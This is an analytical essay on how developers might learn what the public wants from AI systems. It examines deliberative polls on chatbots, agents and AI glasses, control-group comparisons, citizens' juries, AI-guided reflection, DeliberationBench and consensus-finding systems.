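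But the developer chose the style of the chatbot that informed them. Participants were more likely to prefer AI at the end if ChatGPT had often validated their feelings or expressed affection. This is only a correlation, and people who were already warming to the chatbot may have prompted such replies. If the style did contribute, the rise to 43.2% is partly an effect of the product rather than a sign of public demand for AI confidants. Some harms would also take longer than 28 days to notice. For example, a person who has stopped calling her sister may not miss the calls until she needs practical help.

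If a user wants to talk to a chatbot about her divorce tonight, her present wish should count, and holding her to what she said a month ago would be patronising. Setting a default for all users is a different question. Shi and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could encourage users who confide in it to reach out to other people as well. The survey results of 31.6% and 43.2% don't show whether users would want that, because the survey asked whom they would choose to talk to, not what the chatbot should do. Someone who now prefers the chatbot could still want this encouragement, just as people who enjoy gambling sometimes set themselves a limit.

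A developer could ask participants that question after the month of conversations, and again after some weeks without the chatbot. If the two answers agree, they probably reflect more than the chatbot's immediate influence. If they differ, the developer could point this out to the participants, as Keswani and colleagues suggest doing for people whose answers about kidney patients conflict.

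## Deliberative polls on how AI should behave

Deliberative polls are designed to show what people would say if they knew more about a subject, whereas asking the same question again shows whether their answers last. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several deliberative polls on AI, many of them with Meta.

### A weekend on chatbots

The October 2023 forum was about how AI chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers ran it.

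The polling firm YouGov first surveyed 16,344 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, using its panels of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Respondents rated most of the proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). About a third of them, 5,476 people, said they were interested in joining online discussions. The organisers invited 3,974 of them to deliberate and kept the other 1,502 as a control group.

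Invitees received briefing materials that an advisory committee had vetted. The agenda had 38 proposals, each with background and arguments on both sides. On the last weekend of October, 1,545 people took part, with a separate event for each country. They met in small groups by video. Software moderated the discussions by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who had said nothing, intervening when somebody was uncivil and moving the group on to the next proposal. Near the end of each discussion, the group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in a plenary session. After the weekend, participants rated the proposals again, as did 1,108 members of the control group, who had not been briefed or taken part in the discussions.

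### The calculation for one proposal

One proposal was that chatbots should use people's past conversations "to offer the best user experience, even if the user is not informed". American participants gave it an average of 5.11 before the forum and 4.15 afterwards. Over the same period, the American control group went from 5.14 to 4.77. The difference in differences is

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

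= (4.15 − 5.11) − (4.77 − 5.14) = −0.96 + 0.37 = −0.59

Chang and colleagues report −0.595, from unrounded figures. The controls, who stayed at home, therefore changed in the same direction as the participants, by more than a third as much. News about chatbots may have made everybody warier, or people may be more critical of a proposal the second time they see it. The subtraction removes both influences if, without the forum, the participants would have changed as much as the controls. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption, and nobody can check it directly.

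The change looks larger in percentages. Support among the American participants fell from 43.7% to 34.0%, while opposition rose from 35.7% to 51.8%. But Chang and colleagues give only average ratings for the control group, so it is unclear how much of this reversal the forum caused.

### Sixteen changes, four effects

The comparison with controls covers 36 proposals. American participants changed their average rating significantly on 16 of them, by my count of the asterisks in the published table.

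The participants' answers changed significantly differently from the controls', either more or less, on only four. This is partly because subtracting one uncertain change from another gives a more uncertain result, and with about 240 American controls the comparison could easily miss a modest effect. Even so, a developer who looked only at the participants' answers before and after the forum would attribute four times as many effects to it as the comparison supports.

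Across the four countries, 30 of the 144 comparisons were significant. If the forum had had no effect, about seven would have been significant by chance, so some of the 30 are probably flukes. More than seven may be, because the significance tests treat participants as independent, and people who spend a weekend in the same small group may influence each other. With groups of ten and a correlation of just 0.05 between members' answers, the margin of error on the participants' average would be about 20% wider than if their answers were independent.

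Results that recur in several countries are easier to trust. These are the effects on six proposals, with an asterisk for those that Chang and colleagues found significant:

| Chatbots should... | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use past conversations even if the user is not informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| use past conversations if the user is informed and can see and delete them | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
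| take information mainly from the user's national organisations | +0.30 | +1.01* | +0.13 | +0.39 |
| be as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | +0.24 | +0.30 | +0.70* | −0.30 |
| help with a relationship without the other person knowing | −0.73* | +0.45* | +0.27 | −0.27 |
| use online activity with the user's permission | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.27 | +0.23 |

Participants in all four countries became more opposed to the secret use of past conversations and more favorable to the same practice when users know about it and can delete the record. The estimates differ in size, and the German ones are not statistically significant, but the agreement in direction is the forum's most convincing result. The results from the four countries are not fully independent, because all four used the same proposals and moderating software.

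On other questions, the countries' views moved further apart. Before the forum, the share who wanted chatbots to be humanlike ranged from 37.7% in Spain to 47.5% in Brazil. Afterwards, it had risen to 53.7% in Spain and fallen slightly in Germany, to 39.6%, so these results don't support a single worldwide rule on humanlike chatbots.

Participants also became less likely to want constant reminders that a chatbot is a bot. The share who wanted this disclosed in every reply fell from 33.6% to 19% among Americans and from 21.6% to 6% in Spain. Many now preferred a reminder every few questions, or a notice when they first register. In both countries the shift was significantly larger than among the controls. Somebody in the clinic example who moves from "always ask" to "ask above a certain fee" similarly keeps the safeguard but with fewer interruptions.

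### When the control group moves

German participants became slightly less willing to let people use AI secretly in their love lives, with their average falling from 3.16 to 3.04. The row about relationships shows a positive effect because the controls' average fell much further, from 3.88 to 3.31.

This effect depends on the assumption that the participants' scores would also have fallen by more than half a point without the forum. But their scores started well below the controls' and were already below the controls' final level. It seems at least as likely that the two groups had different views at the start and converged for reasons unrelated to the forum.

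This problem was wider in Germany. Participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before deliberation, when chance would produce about two such differences. Chang and colleagues consider the gaps small, and both groups were generally on the same side of the scale. However, five of the eight significant German effects concern proposals on which the groups already differed, and all five are in the direction that would close the gap. The largest effect, +1.01 for national organisations, partly reflects this convergence. The controls fell from 6.02 to 5.49 while the participants rose from 5.32 to 5.80, so about half of the effect comes from the controls, who did not deliberate. But the participants ended up higher than the controls, which convergence alone would not explain.

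The Brazilian result on past conversations doesn't have this weakness, because the participants were already less favourable than the controls and the forum made them even less so.

### Answers that stayed the same

The average ratings of some proposals did not change significantly in any of the four countries. One was the use of online activity with permission, which 67.7% of participants in the United States supported before the forum and 70.6% supported afterwards. Another was letting people use AI to help with a relationship if the other person knows about it.

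Chang and colleagues reasonably argue that these results deserve as much attention as the changes, because participants kept their opinions after hearing the counterarguments. The 67.7% before deliberation might have included many people who had never thought about the drawbacks of giving permission, but the 70.6% afterward had at least had the chance to hear them. A developer who finds no change has therefore learned that support for the rule held up when it could have fallen.

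An opinion may survive deliberation because the briefing left out the best objection to it, so how well deliberation tests opinions depends on the arguments people hear. The organisers matched each participant's answers from before and after deliberation for their significance tests, so they could also have reported how many people switched sides when the average stayed steady.

Discussion did not remove all disagreement between groups either. Before the forum, Americans under 45 were about 20 to 40 percentage points more favourable than older Americans to several proposals, including letting people use chatbots for romantic relationships. These gaps shrank only a little afterwards. If older and younger people still disagree after discussing an issue, a developer has a better reason to let users choose a setting than to impose either view.

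Other participants arrived with no opinion. The share of Americans who said they didn't know whether a chatbot with an entertaining personality should refuse questions outside that role fell from 23.5% before the forum to 12.9% afterwards. Support rose from 42.7% to 58.3%, while opposition fell by less than three points. Much of the new support may therefore have come from people who had held no view, which fits the claim that people form preferences about unfamiliar cases as they discuss them. It is less clear whether the discussion helped them decide, because the control group may also have become more decided by the second survey, and the published tables don't include its "don't know" answers.

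### The people who did not come

Of the people invited to deliberate, 38.9% took part and completed the second survey, while 73.8% of the controls completed it. This gap is to be expected because deliberating took a weekend and the controls only had to fill in a questionnaire. But it means that the final groups may differ in ways that the original groups did not.

Suppose organisers invite 1,000 people to a forum and keep another 1,000 as controls. In each group, half the people follow the news about AI closely and half ignore it. During the month, a privacy scandal lowers the news followers' rating of a proposal by one point and leaves everybody else's unchanged. The forum changes nobody's mind. News followers are more likely to attend because they are more willing to spend a weekend talking about AI.

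| Who finishes | News followers | Others | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 300 | 90 | −0.77 |
| Controls | 370 | 370 | −0.50 |

The difference in differences is −0.27, even though the forum had no effect. Comparing the groups' first ratings would not reveal this bias, because both kinds of people could have started with the same opinion. The bias in a real forum could be larger or smaller, and either positive or negative.

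Organisers could deal with much of this by sending the second survey to everyone they invited, not only those who attended, as happened in 2023. Suppose 40% of those invited attend, and the average change among everyone invited is 0.24 points more negative than among the controls. If the organisers assigned people to the two groups at random, and an invitation alone changes nobody's mind, the effect on those who attended is −0.24 / 0.40 = −0.6 points. This method works only if most of the absentees answer the survey.

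Low turnout also affects whom the results represent. The 1,545 participants were 9.4% of the people YouGov had first interviewed. YouGov weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but these weights cannot correct for an interest in AI. People who volunteer for a weekend about chatbots are probably keener on them than others of the same age and education, and around 60% of participants had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT came out. Chang and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the results apply to each country's general population.

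### Sick leave, refugees and parole

Researchers in Norway drew 24,001 people at random from the population instead of using a survey panel, and recruited 207 of them, fewer than 1%. In the experiment, 118 people deliberated for a day in June or September 2022 and 89 served as controls, according to *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), published in *AI & Society*.

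They considered whether public authorities should use AI to decide which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, where to settle refugees, and which prisoners to release on parole. Both groups rated each use from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as neutral.

| Use of AI | Participants: before | After | Controls: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
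| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 |
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 |
| Parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

The differences in differences are 0.80, 0.88 and 0.97 points, and slightly higher in the researchers' statistical model, between about 0.85 and 1.0. Relative to the length of the scale, these effects are larger than any in the 2023 forum. On parole, participants went from leaning against the use of AI to leaning in favour, while the control group's views barely changed.

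Perhaps few people had thought about these uses before, so a day of information made a large difference. Participants may also have trusted the experts, or the briefing may have presented the case for AI better than the case against it. Experiments on information, private reflection and discussion are better suited to distinguishing between these explanations.

Norway's population registers let the researchers compare participants with everyone in the original sample. Income was similar, but 61% of participants had higher education, against 37% of the whole sample, and 81% had voted in the last national election, against 69%. Few participants were over 70. When the researchers weighted the results to match the population by age, gender and county, the effects were nearly the same. But they did not weight by education or voting, where participants differed most from the original sample, so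 this check would not have shown whether graduates are more easily persuaded by experts.

### From chatbots to agents and glasses

In October 2024, the Stanford lab and Meta held a forum on AI agents with about 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of about 1,000. The lab is part of Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law, whose *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* summarises the results.

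Participants discussed 19 proposals. They wanted users to actively choose whether agents remember their past actions and preferences, rather than have agents remember by default or ask only once. They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything, and they were uneasy about agents completing tasks on their own without making this clear to the user. Yet after the forum, fewer of them agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive. They seem to have objected more to agents acting without the user's knowledge than to agents taking the initiative.

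At the Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025, the 503 American and Indian participants were likewise more open to agents handling medical and financial tasks when there were safeguards such as final approval. They may already have held this view before the forum. Neither Meta's summary nor the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's gives percentages or a comparison with controls, so the size of any change is unclear. Participants in both countries also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking users about it and, according to Meta, not by inferring it from a user's location or language.

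In another forum that month, whose full results are available, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses with cameras (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The questions closely resemble the clinic example. Participants rated three ways for the glasses to decide when to capture what the wearer sees.

| AI glasses should... | Support before | Support after | Opposition before | Opposition after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
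| decide for themselves when to capture | 18.2% | 16.0% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| work out what to capture, but ask permission first | 41.3% | 46.0% | 29.4% | 32.9% |
| capture only when the wearer directs them to | 72.5% | 85.5% | 8.5% | 3.4% |

Most people in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey preferred an agent that asks first, but in this poll, glasses that ask permission did not win majority support, even after the discussion. The proposal's wording may partly explain this, because it described the request for permission as an interruption. But participants could also support an option that gave them more control, and most did. A camera is different from a booking agent, and many people who want to direct their glasses may still welcome an agent that finds an appointment by itself. Still, if a question offers no stronger form of control, a developer should be careful about concluding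 from it that people want approval prompts.

The lab also surveyed a control group for this forum, but the report compares it with the participants only at the start. The 13-point increase in support for directing the glasses is therefore not adjusted for any change in the control group. In 2023, such before-and-after changes often shrank when compared with those in the control group.

Many participants also still lacked basic knowledge of language models after the forum. While 55.0% could say what it means for a model to hallucinate, up from 38.4%, only 13.4% correctly identified what kind of data such models use, up from 12.0%. People can decide whether they want a camera running at dinner without understanding training data, but they may need to understand it before judging what a company should do with their recordings.

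### Who chooses the questions

Meta selected the four countries for the 2023 forum. Many of the experts came from the advisory committee that vetted the briefing materials, so participants who doubted something in the materials often had to raise it with members of the committee that had approved it.

The wording of the proposals may well have raised support for them both before and after deliberation. All three proposals about past conversations said the purpose was to offer the best user experience, and the proposals about emotional cues mentioned "the greatest potential support". None mentioned advertising or leaks. Participants could read counterarguments in the briefing, but both surveys repeated the benefit each time they asked for a rating. Because the wording stayed the same, it can't easily explain the changes in support, but developers who want a value target usually care about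 the level of support.

There is some evidence against a crude kind of sponsor influence. Participants in forums that Meta helped to organise turned against two practices that a sponsor might have wanted them to approve: using conversations without telling users, and glasses that start filming on their own.

An agenda can still favour a sponsor without biasing any answer, because participants can vote only on the questions they are given. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, the 2025 forum concerned technology policy and product development decisions that involve difficult trade-offs. In the clinic example, a forum on product decisions could consider whether an agent should ask before it books, but might never discuss whether clinics should keep some appointments for people who telephone.

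According to The Living Library's *Big tech driven deliberative projects*, Malkin and Alnemr examine who commissioned deliberative projects driven by large technology companies, what remit the participants had and what came of the results. The same questions are worth asking about any company-sponsored poll.

A legislature can supply an agenda instead. The proposals in the lab's October 2025 poll on AI regulation came from Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about consumers, and participants discussed the law's consequences for work, healthcare and housing. The options therefore didn't come from a company with a product to launch, though that alone doesn't make the briefing neutral.

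The moderating software also applies the same rules to every group. This protects against a domineering human moderator, but any slant in the software would affect all the groups. In the forum on glasses, more than 90% of participants agreed that the software gave everyone a chance to take part, while 20% agreed that it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. Organisers could test for slant in the briefing by having a critic of the sponsor write a second version and giving each version to half the groups at random. If both halves reached the same conclusion, who had paid for the event would matter much less.

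### How long the results last

In October 2023, the share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from 49.8% before deliberating to 54.4% afterwards. In November 2025, it rose from 38.2% to 47.2% in a new American sample. Even after deliberating, the 2025 participants were less positive than the 2023 participants had been beforehand. This suggests that opinion can change more over two years than over a weekend of deliberation, although the comparison is rough because the forums had different subjects and participants.

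AI systems also change. The 2023 forum was about chatbots, and a year later the lab and Meta had moved on to agents. Norway's experiment took place in 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. According to the study, Norwegians reported knowing more about AI in 2023 than in 2021. A government that relied on the 2022 result would be using the considered views of people who had never used ChatGPT.

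In the forum on glasses, the organisers asked participants to imagine a time ten years from now when many people wear them. Support for leaving the wearer in control was 82.6%, close to the 85.5% for the present day. This suggests that people's objection doesn't depend only on the glasses being unusual. But participants were only imagining being used to the glasses, so their answers remain hypothetical.

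The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab says that informed public opinion can give companies "durable steers". But the 2023 and 2024 forums, the forum on glasses and the Norwegian experiment each surveyed people only once before the event and once after it, so none of them shows whether the opinions last. The lab planned another Industry-Wide Forum with more companies for 2026, but *Understanding AI Adoption*, its announcement of a symposium held that July, still listed only the 2025 forum. In any case, a forum with new participants would not show whether the earlier ones had kept their views.

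A third survey of the same people would have to include the controls, and its results would need careful reading. Suppose that six months after the 2023 forum, the American participants still rated the secret use of past conversations at 4.15, while the controls' rating had fallen from 4.77 to 4.18. The difference in differences would be zero even though the participants had kept their new view, because the controls had come to share it, perhaps after reading about a data leak. It would also be zero if the participants had returned to 4.74 and the controls had stayed at 4.77, but then the participants would have gone back to roughly what people who never deliberated thought. A developer who had banned the practice because of the forum would have good reason to keep the ban in the first case and to re-examine the evidence for it in the second.

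## Experiments on information, private reflection and discussion

A control group shows how much a deliberative poll as a whole changed people's answers, but not whether the change came from the briefing, the experts or the discussion. If the briefing causes most of the change, a developer could post it to people with a questionnaire and avoid paying for a weekend event. But if people need to hear an objection from somebody who disagrees, the developer has to provide the discussion or find a substitute for it.

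### Changes of mind before the discussion

In January 2000, twelve Australians sat on a citizens' jury about the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through a coastal rainforest. In the information phase, they visited the forest, received briefings and questioned witnesses. They then held a formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, found that the jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the discussion. For example, jurors who had feared for the nearby coral reefs were much less worried by the time the discussion began. Goodin and Niemeyer attributed this largely to "deliberation within", in which people weigh reasons privately and imagine what others would say.

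If Goodin and Niemeyer are right, people can do most of the work of making up their minds in private. Landemore and Mercier (2012), in *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within*, doubt that the jury shows this. The jurors had talked over lunch and decided together what to ask the witnesses. They also knew that a formal discussion was coming, which gave them a reason to look for positions they could defend. Goodin and Niemeyer's answer to the first point was that the road had been controversial for years, so informal talk had already had its chance to change minds. The second point is harder to answer, because a jury of twelve with no control group can't show whether its members would have thought as hard if they had expected to keep their conclusions to themselves.

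The information phase in Australia also lasted three times as long as the discussion. Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, gave each phase a full day. They ran three juries in Scotland, with 47 members in total, on the principles for deciding about wind farms. Jurors filled in questionnaires at the start, after hearing the witnesses, after two or three weeks at home, and after the discussion. The table shows how far the average attitude moved in each period; a minus sign means a shift against wind power.

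| Attitude scale | Hearing witnesses | Weeks at home | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind power and energy policy (−12 to 12) | −3.11 | −0.02 | −0.81 |
| Wind farms in the area (−14 to 14) | −2.36 | +0.19 | −0.53 |
| Planning of wind farms (−14 to 14) | −2.23 | −0.22 | −0.49 |

Most of the change again came when the jurors heard the witnesses. During the weeks at home, 88% of the jurors looked for more information, but the averages barely changed. Averages can hide changes in opposite directions, so the last column may understate the effect of the discussion.

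Whichever phase comes first has the first chance to change a weak opinion. Thompson and colleagues cite Canadian citizens' assemblies that held discussions both before and after the information phase, and there too the information had the most influence.

All these jurors expected a discussion, so researchers who want to measure the effect of information alone need people who receive it without expecting one. Thompson and colleagues describe such a comparison from Ireland in 2011. A control group received the same information packs as the participants but did not meet, and its members changed their opinions less than the participants did. Some of them may not have read the packs, but some people would also not read a briefing that a developer posted to their homes.

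*Citizen participation in a deliberative poll* (2007) examined a 2002 poll on a bill of rights and found that exposure to information didn't predict who changed their attitudes. Fair treatment and how strongly people identified with the event didn't predict it either.

### Private reflection, with and without a questioner

A cleaner test gives everyone the same information and then varies what they do with it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 Americans read a short neutral text about one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid, or live facial recognition by police. After rating the policy on a seven-point scale, they spent seven minutes on a randomly assigned task.

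One group talked to a language model instructed to stay neutral and ask questions. Another wrote answers to fixed questions about the same matters, namely what they thought, what they knew or only assumed, and how an opponent might reason. The rest watched an unrelated video. Everybody then rated the policy again, discussed it by text in groups of three, and rated it a third time. The averages below are based on the size of each change in rating, regardless of direction.

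| | Questions from AI | Written reflection | Unrelated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their rating before the discussion | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average change before the discussion, in points | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average change from first rating to last, in points | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The people who watched a video had no new reason to change their ratings, so their 0.24-point change is probably mostly due to answers varying whenever a question is repeated. The AI's questions added about 0.18 points to that change, and writing alone added 0.06.

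During the discussion the order reversed, with people who had watched the video changing by 0.70 points and people who had talked to the AI by 0.55. By the end, the total changes were nearly the same. The reflection seems to have brought forward changes that the discussion would have caused anyway. In the AI group, however, the changes before and during the discussion add up to 0.97 points, well above the overall change of 0.73, so some participants must have moved one way while reflecting and back again while talking.

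This is better evidence for an effect of discussion than the citizens' juries provide. With information held constant, people who had done no structured reflection changed much more during discussion than before it. But everyone in the experiment later joined a discussion. A fourth group that watched a second video instead would have shown how much of the 0.70 was also instability.

Written reflection is the closest that any of these experiments comes to private articulation, and it had little effect, making people's positions 0.14 standard deviations more extreme than the video did. Landemore and Mercier explain such results by arguing that people developed reasoning mainly to persuade others and judge their arguments, so someone reasoning alone tends to collect support for what she already thinks. The measured effect is small and came from one of many exploratory comparisons, so it could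 be a fluke. Still, a developer who adds a text box to a survey should not expect it to make people face counterarguments as an opponent would.

The AI's questions had a larger effect than the same questions on paper, even though no other person was listening. Perhaps people need to be pressed, and a program can do that. Li and colleagues also found better arguments in the discussions that followed. About 62% of the groups that had talked to the AI scored above the median group that had watched the video, on an index of how well they gave reasons and respected counterarguments. Only groups whose members held opposing views showed this improvement.

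One weakness is that the language model that questioned the participants also scored their discussions, so it may have given higher scores to the style of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of another model and with human judgements of 108 messages, and found them consistent.

### A language model in place of the group

If a program can ask the questions, it might also be able to raise the objections, and a developer would then not need to bring a group together. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tested how far conversations with language models change people's opinions in the same way as deliberative polls. It used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered twelve topics, six of which were about chatbots and came from the Meta forum of October 2023. The others included taxes,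 benefits, energy and voting.

In one experiment, 4,088 American participants rated a few proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, chatted with one of six language models, and rated the proposals again. The six models each came from a different company and included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic, and the instructions encouraged them to explore their own views with the model as a discussion partner. The other quarter talked about travel, to separate the effect of discussing the topic from that of using a chatbot, which could itself change what people think about chatbots. Conversations on the policy topics lasted about ten minutes, and participants sent an average of 6.6 messages.

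About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Ratings moved up or down by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions. Some of this movement is again due to instability in the ratings.

The main result is that proposals whose average support rose in the deliberative polls tended to do better in the conversations too. This association was statistically significant for both the political questions and the chatbot questions, but not among people who had talked about travel.

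The travel group was only a third as large as the other, which makes it harder to detect an association there. A significant result in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the associations differ. Hewitt and colleagues would have had to compare the two associations directly to show that.

Changes can also be correlated across proposals and still differ greatly on any one of them. Suppose a poll changed the average ratings of three proposals by −1, 0 and +1, and conversations with a model changed them by +0.1, +0.3 and +0.5. The correlation would be perfect, even though the conversations raised support for the first proposal and the poll lowered it. The polls' figures are also before-and-after changes among participants, and in the 2023 forum the control group made some of the same changes without deliberating.

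After the conversations, the standard deviation of people's ratings rose by 0.11 points on the political questions and 0.10 on the chatbot questions, whereas in the polls it fell by 0.13. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the conversations. The rise in standard deviation was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so it isn't certain that the conversations increased disagreement, but it is clearer that they didn't reduce it.

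Hewitt and colleagues suggest that people may have heard what they wanted to hear from the models, more than they would have from an opponent in a group, but their data don't confirm it. A group could also have reduced the spread for bad reasons, such as members giving in to pressure. Nobody knows which explanation is right, because the people who talked to a model and the people who attended the polls were different samples, years apart, with different briefings.

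These results are mixed evidence for the claim that people must state their wishes to others. The participants had no audience and did not have to justify their views to anyone with a stake in the answer, yet on the whole their views moved in directions similar to a forum's. This fits the idea that people discover what they want once they hear the main facts and arguments, wherever they hear them. It also gives a developer some reason to think that a cheap conversation can predict which way a forum will move opinion on average. But the benchmark compares averages, and a person can move in the same direction as a forum without reaching a settled view. Nobody asked these participants again a month later or presented them with a new objection to see whether their views held.

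In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that a model could shift people's opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll while giving them faulty arguments or only one side of the story. They oppose training models to match the polls, and treat a missing or negative correlation between the model's effects and the polls' as a warning. They also have to assume that a different random sample of the public would have reached the same conclusions in the polls, which may not be true.

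The six models had much the same influence. Participants found GPT-5 less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than the others, but it changed their views about as much. Hewitt and colleagues find this similarity encouraging, but it is a problem for a developer who wants several independent groups to reach the same rule. If a thousand people each talk privately to a chatbot and every chatbot leans the same way, their agreement may reflect that shared lean rather than a thousand separate deliberations. The companies that make the chatbots also have an interest in how people answer questions about chatbots.

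### Groups that never speak to each other

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues used a system they called the Habermas Machine to let small groups deliberate without talking to each other. Each member wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model then drafted statements for the whole group, and a second model predicted how strongly each member would endorse each draft. Members saw the best drafts, criticised the winning statement in writing, and received a revised version.

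The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) recounts that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them higher for clarity and fairness. Only about 56% preferred the AI's version, and the human mediators were other participants rather than professionals. Many participants' views also moved closer together.

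These people put their opinions into words and learned what others thought, without speaking to one another. The machine also gave them no briefing, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes, so expert information can't explain the convergence. Other people's reasons, even secondhand, seem to have been enough to produce it. This gives some support to Habermas's claim that people need others, though it suggests that they don't need an audience.

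But people can endorse a common statement without wanting what is in it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains that "common ground" means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which need not be what they deeply believe. Everyone in the clinic example might endorse the statement "Agents should respect people's control over their money without interrupting them needlessly," but a developer could not tell from it whether the agent should ask before paying a forty-dollar fee. A system that searches for statements with wide support may favor vague wording like this, since an exact fee limit would lose some people's support.

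*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection to consensus as an aim. Volpe argues that Habermas did not hold that discussions should aim at consensus, and that a system that optimises for it may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views in communication with each other. A separate study, described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, found that people were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI ran it, especially those already sceptical of AI. A developer who used such a system to ask about AI would lose some of the people most likely to object.

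Some researchers have simulated the whole group. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reviews 1,980 discussions among five language models on twelve topics from real citizens' assemblies. The models were as polite as people and gave reasons as readily. But they started with about a third of the diversity of human groups, and their views moved further apart as they talked, whereas people's views usually move closer together. Giving the models different personas didn't produce the human pattern.

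Flechtner used a measure that could also help with human forums, because it tests whether a discussion has improved people's reasoning without requiring them to agree. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as the risk of a wrong charge, and rank the possible rules. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate how similar their ratings are (r_c) and how similar their rankings are (r_p), both as correlations. The Deliberative Reason Index is

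DRI = 1 − 2 × the average of |r_c − r_p| over all pairs

Suppose two people have nearly the same concerns about AI agents (r_c = 0.9) but rank the rules quite differently (r_p = 0.1). The index for this pair is 1 − 2 × (0.9 − 0.1) = −0.6. One of them may have misunderstood what a rule would do. If a discussion clears this up and their rankings become similar (r_p = 0.8), the index rises to 0.8. Two people with opposite concerns and opposite rankings also score well, since their different rankings fit their different concerns.

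According to Flechtner, the index reliably rises in successful human deliberations. Simon Niemeyer helped develop it twenty years after the study of the Australian jury. In *How Deliberation Happens*, he and several co-authors now endorse the view that people reason poorly alone but not in groups. This view is compatible with the jury study, because jurors could have changed their minds mostly while listening to witnesses and still have needed one another to work out which option followed from their concerns.

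### Choosing without knowing one's own position

Some methods change people's answers without discussion, by changing what people know about themselves. John Rawls proposed that people choose principles of justice as if behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tried this in five studies with 2,508 participants in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*.

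In one experiment by Weidinger and colleagues, participants played a harvesting game in which some players had fields full of trees and others had very few. They chose between two principles for an AI assistant: raise the group's total harvest by helping the players who were already doing well, or help whoever was worst off. Participants who chose behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing which field they would get, chose to help the worst-off more often than participants who knew. They were also more likely to stand by that principle after they learned their position, when some had a selfish reason to abandon it. The researchers found that people behind the veil thought more about fairness, and that neither their politics nor their attitude to risk explained the result.

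This is good evidence that people can reach a principle they will stand by without public argument. The veil made people consider a position other than their own, as an opponent in a discussion might. It is less clear that it improved their judgement. People who have just chosen a principle may stick to it to seem consistent, even to themselves, in which case the researchers measured commitment rather than the quality of the judgement.

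The veil of ignorance also suits only some questions. It is useful for judging a rule that gives cancelled clinic appointments to whichever agent answers first, because a user with a fast agent has an interest in keeping that rule. But whether an agent should ask a user before paying from her account is mostly her own business, and she would give a worse answer if facts about her finances were hidden from her. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) reports the researchers' caution that they studied one kind of AI assistant, in a harvesting scenario, and that other applications and cultures might give different results.

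### When giving reasons leads people astray

Unlike the studies above, *Thinking Too Much* (1991) found a drawback to putting a view into words. The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.11 with the experts' judgement, compared with 0.55 for students who just tasted and rated.

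Wilson and Schooler argue that people do not fully know the causes of their preferences. When they have to explain a preference, they give reasons that are easy to put into words, and then adjust the preference to fit those reasons. Someone explaining why an AI agent should ask before it pays may say that she worries about being overcharged, because that is easy to say, when she actually dislikes feeling hurried. If she believes this explanation, she might accept an agent that guarantees refunds and then find that she still hates using it.

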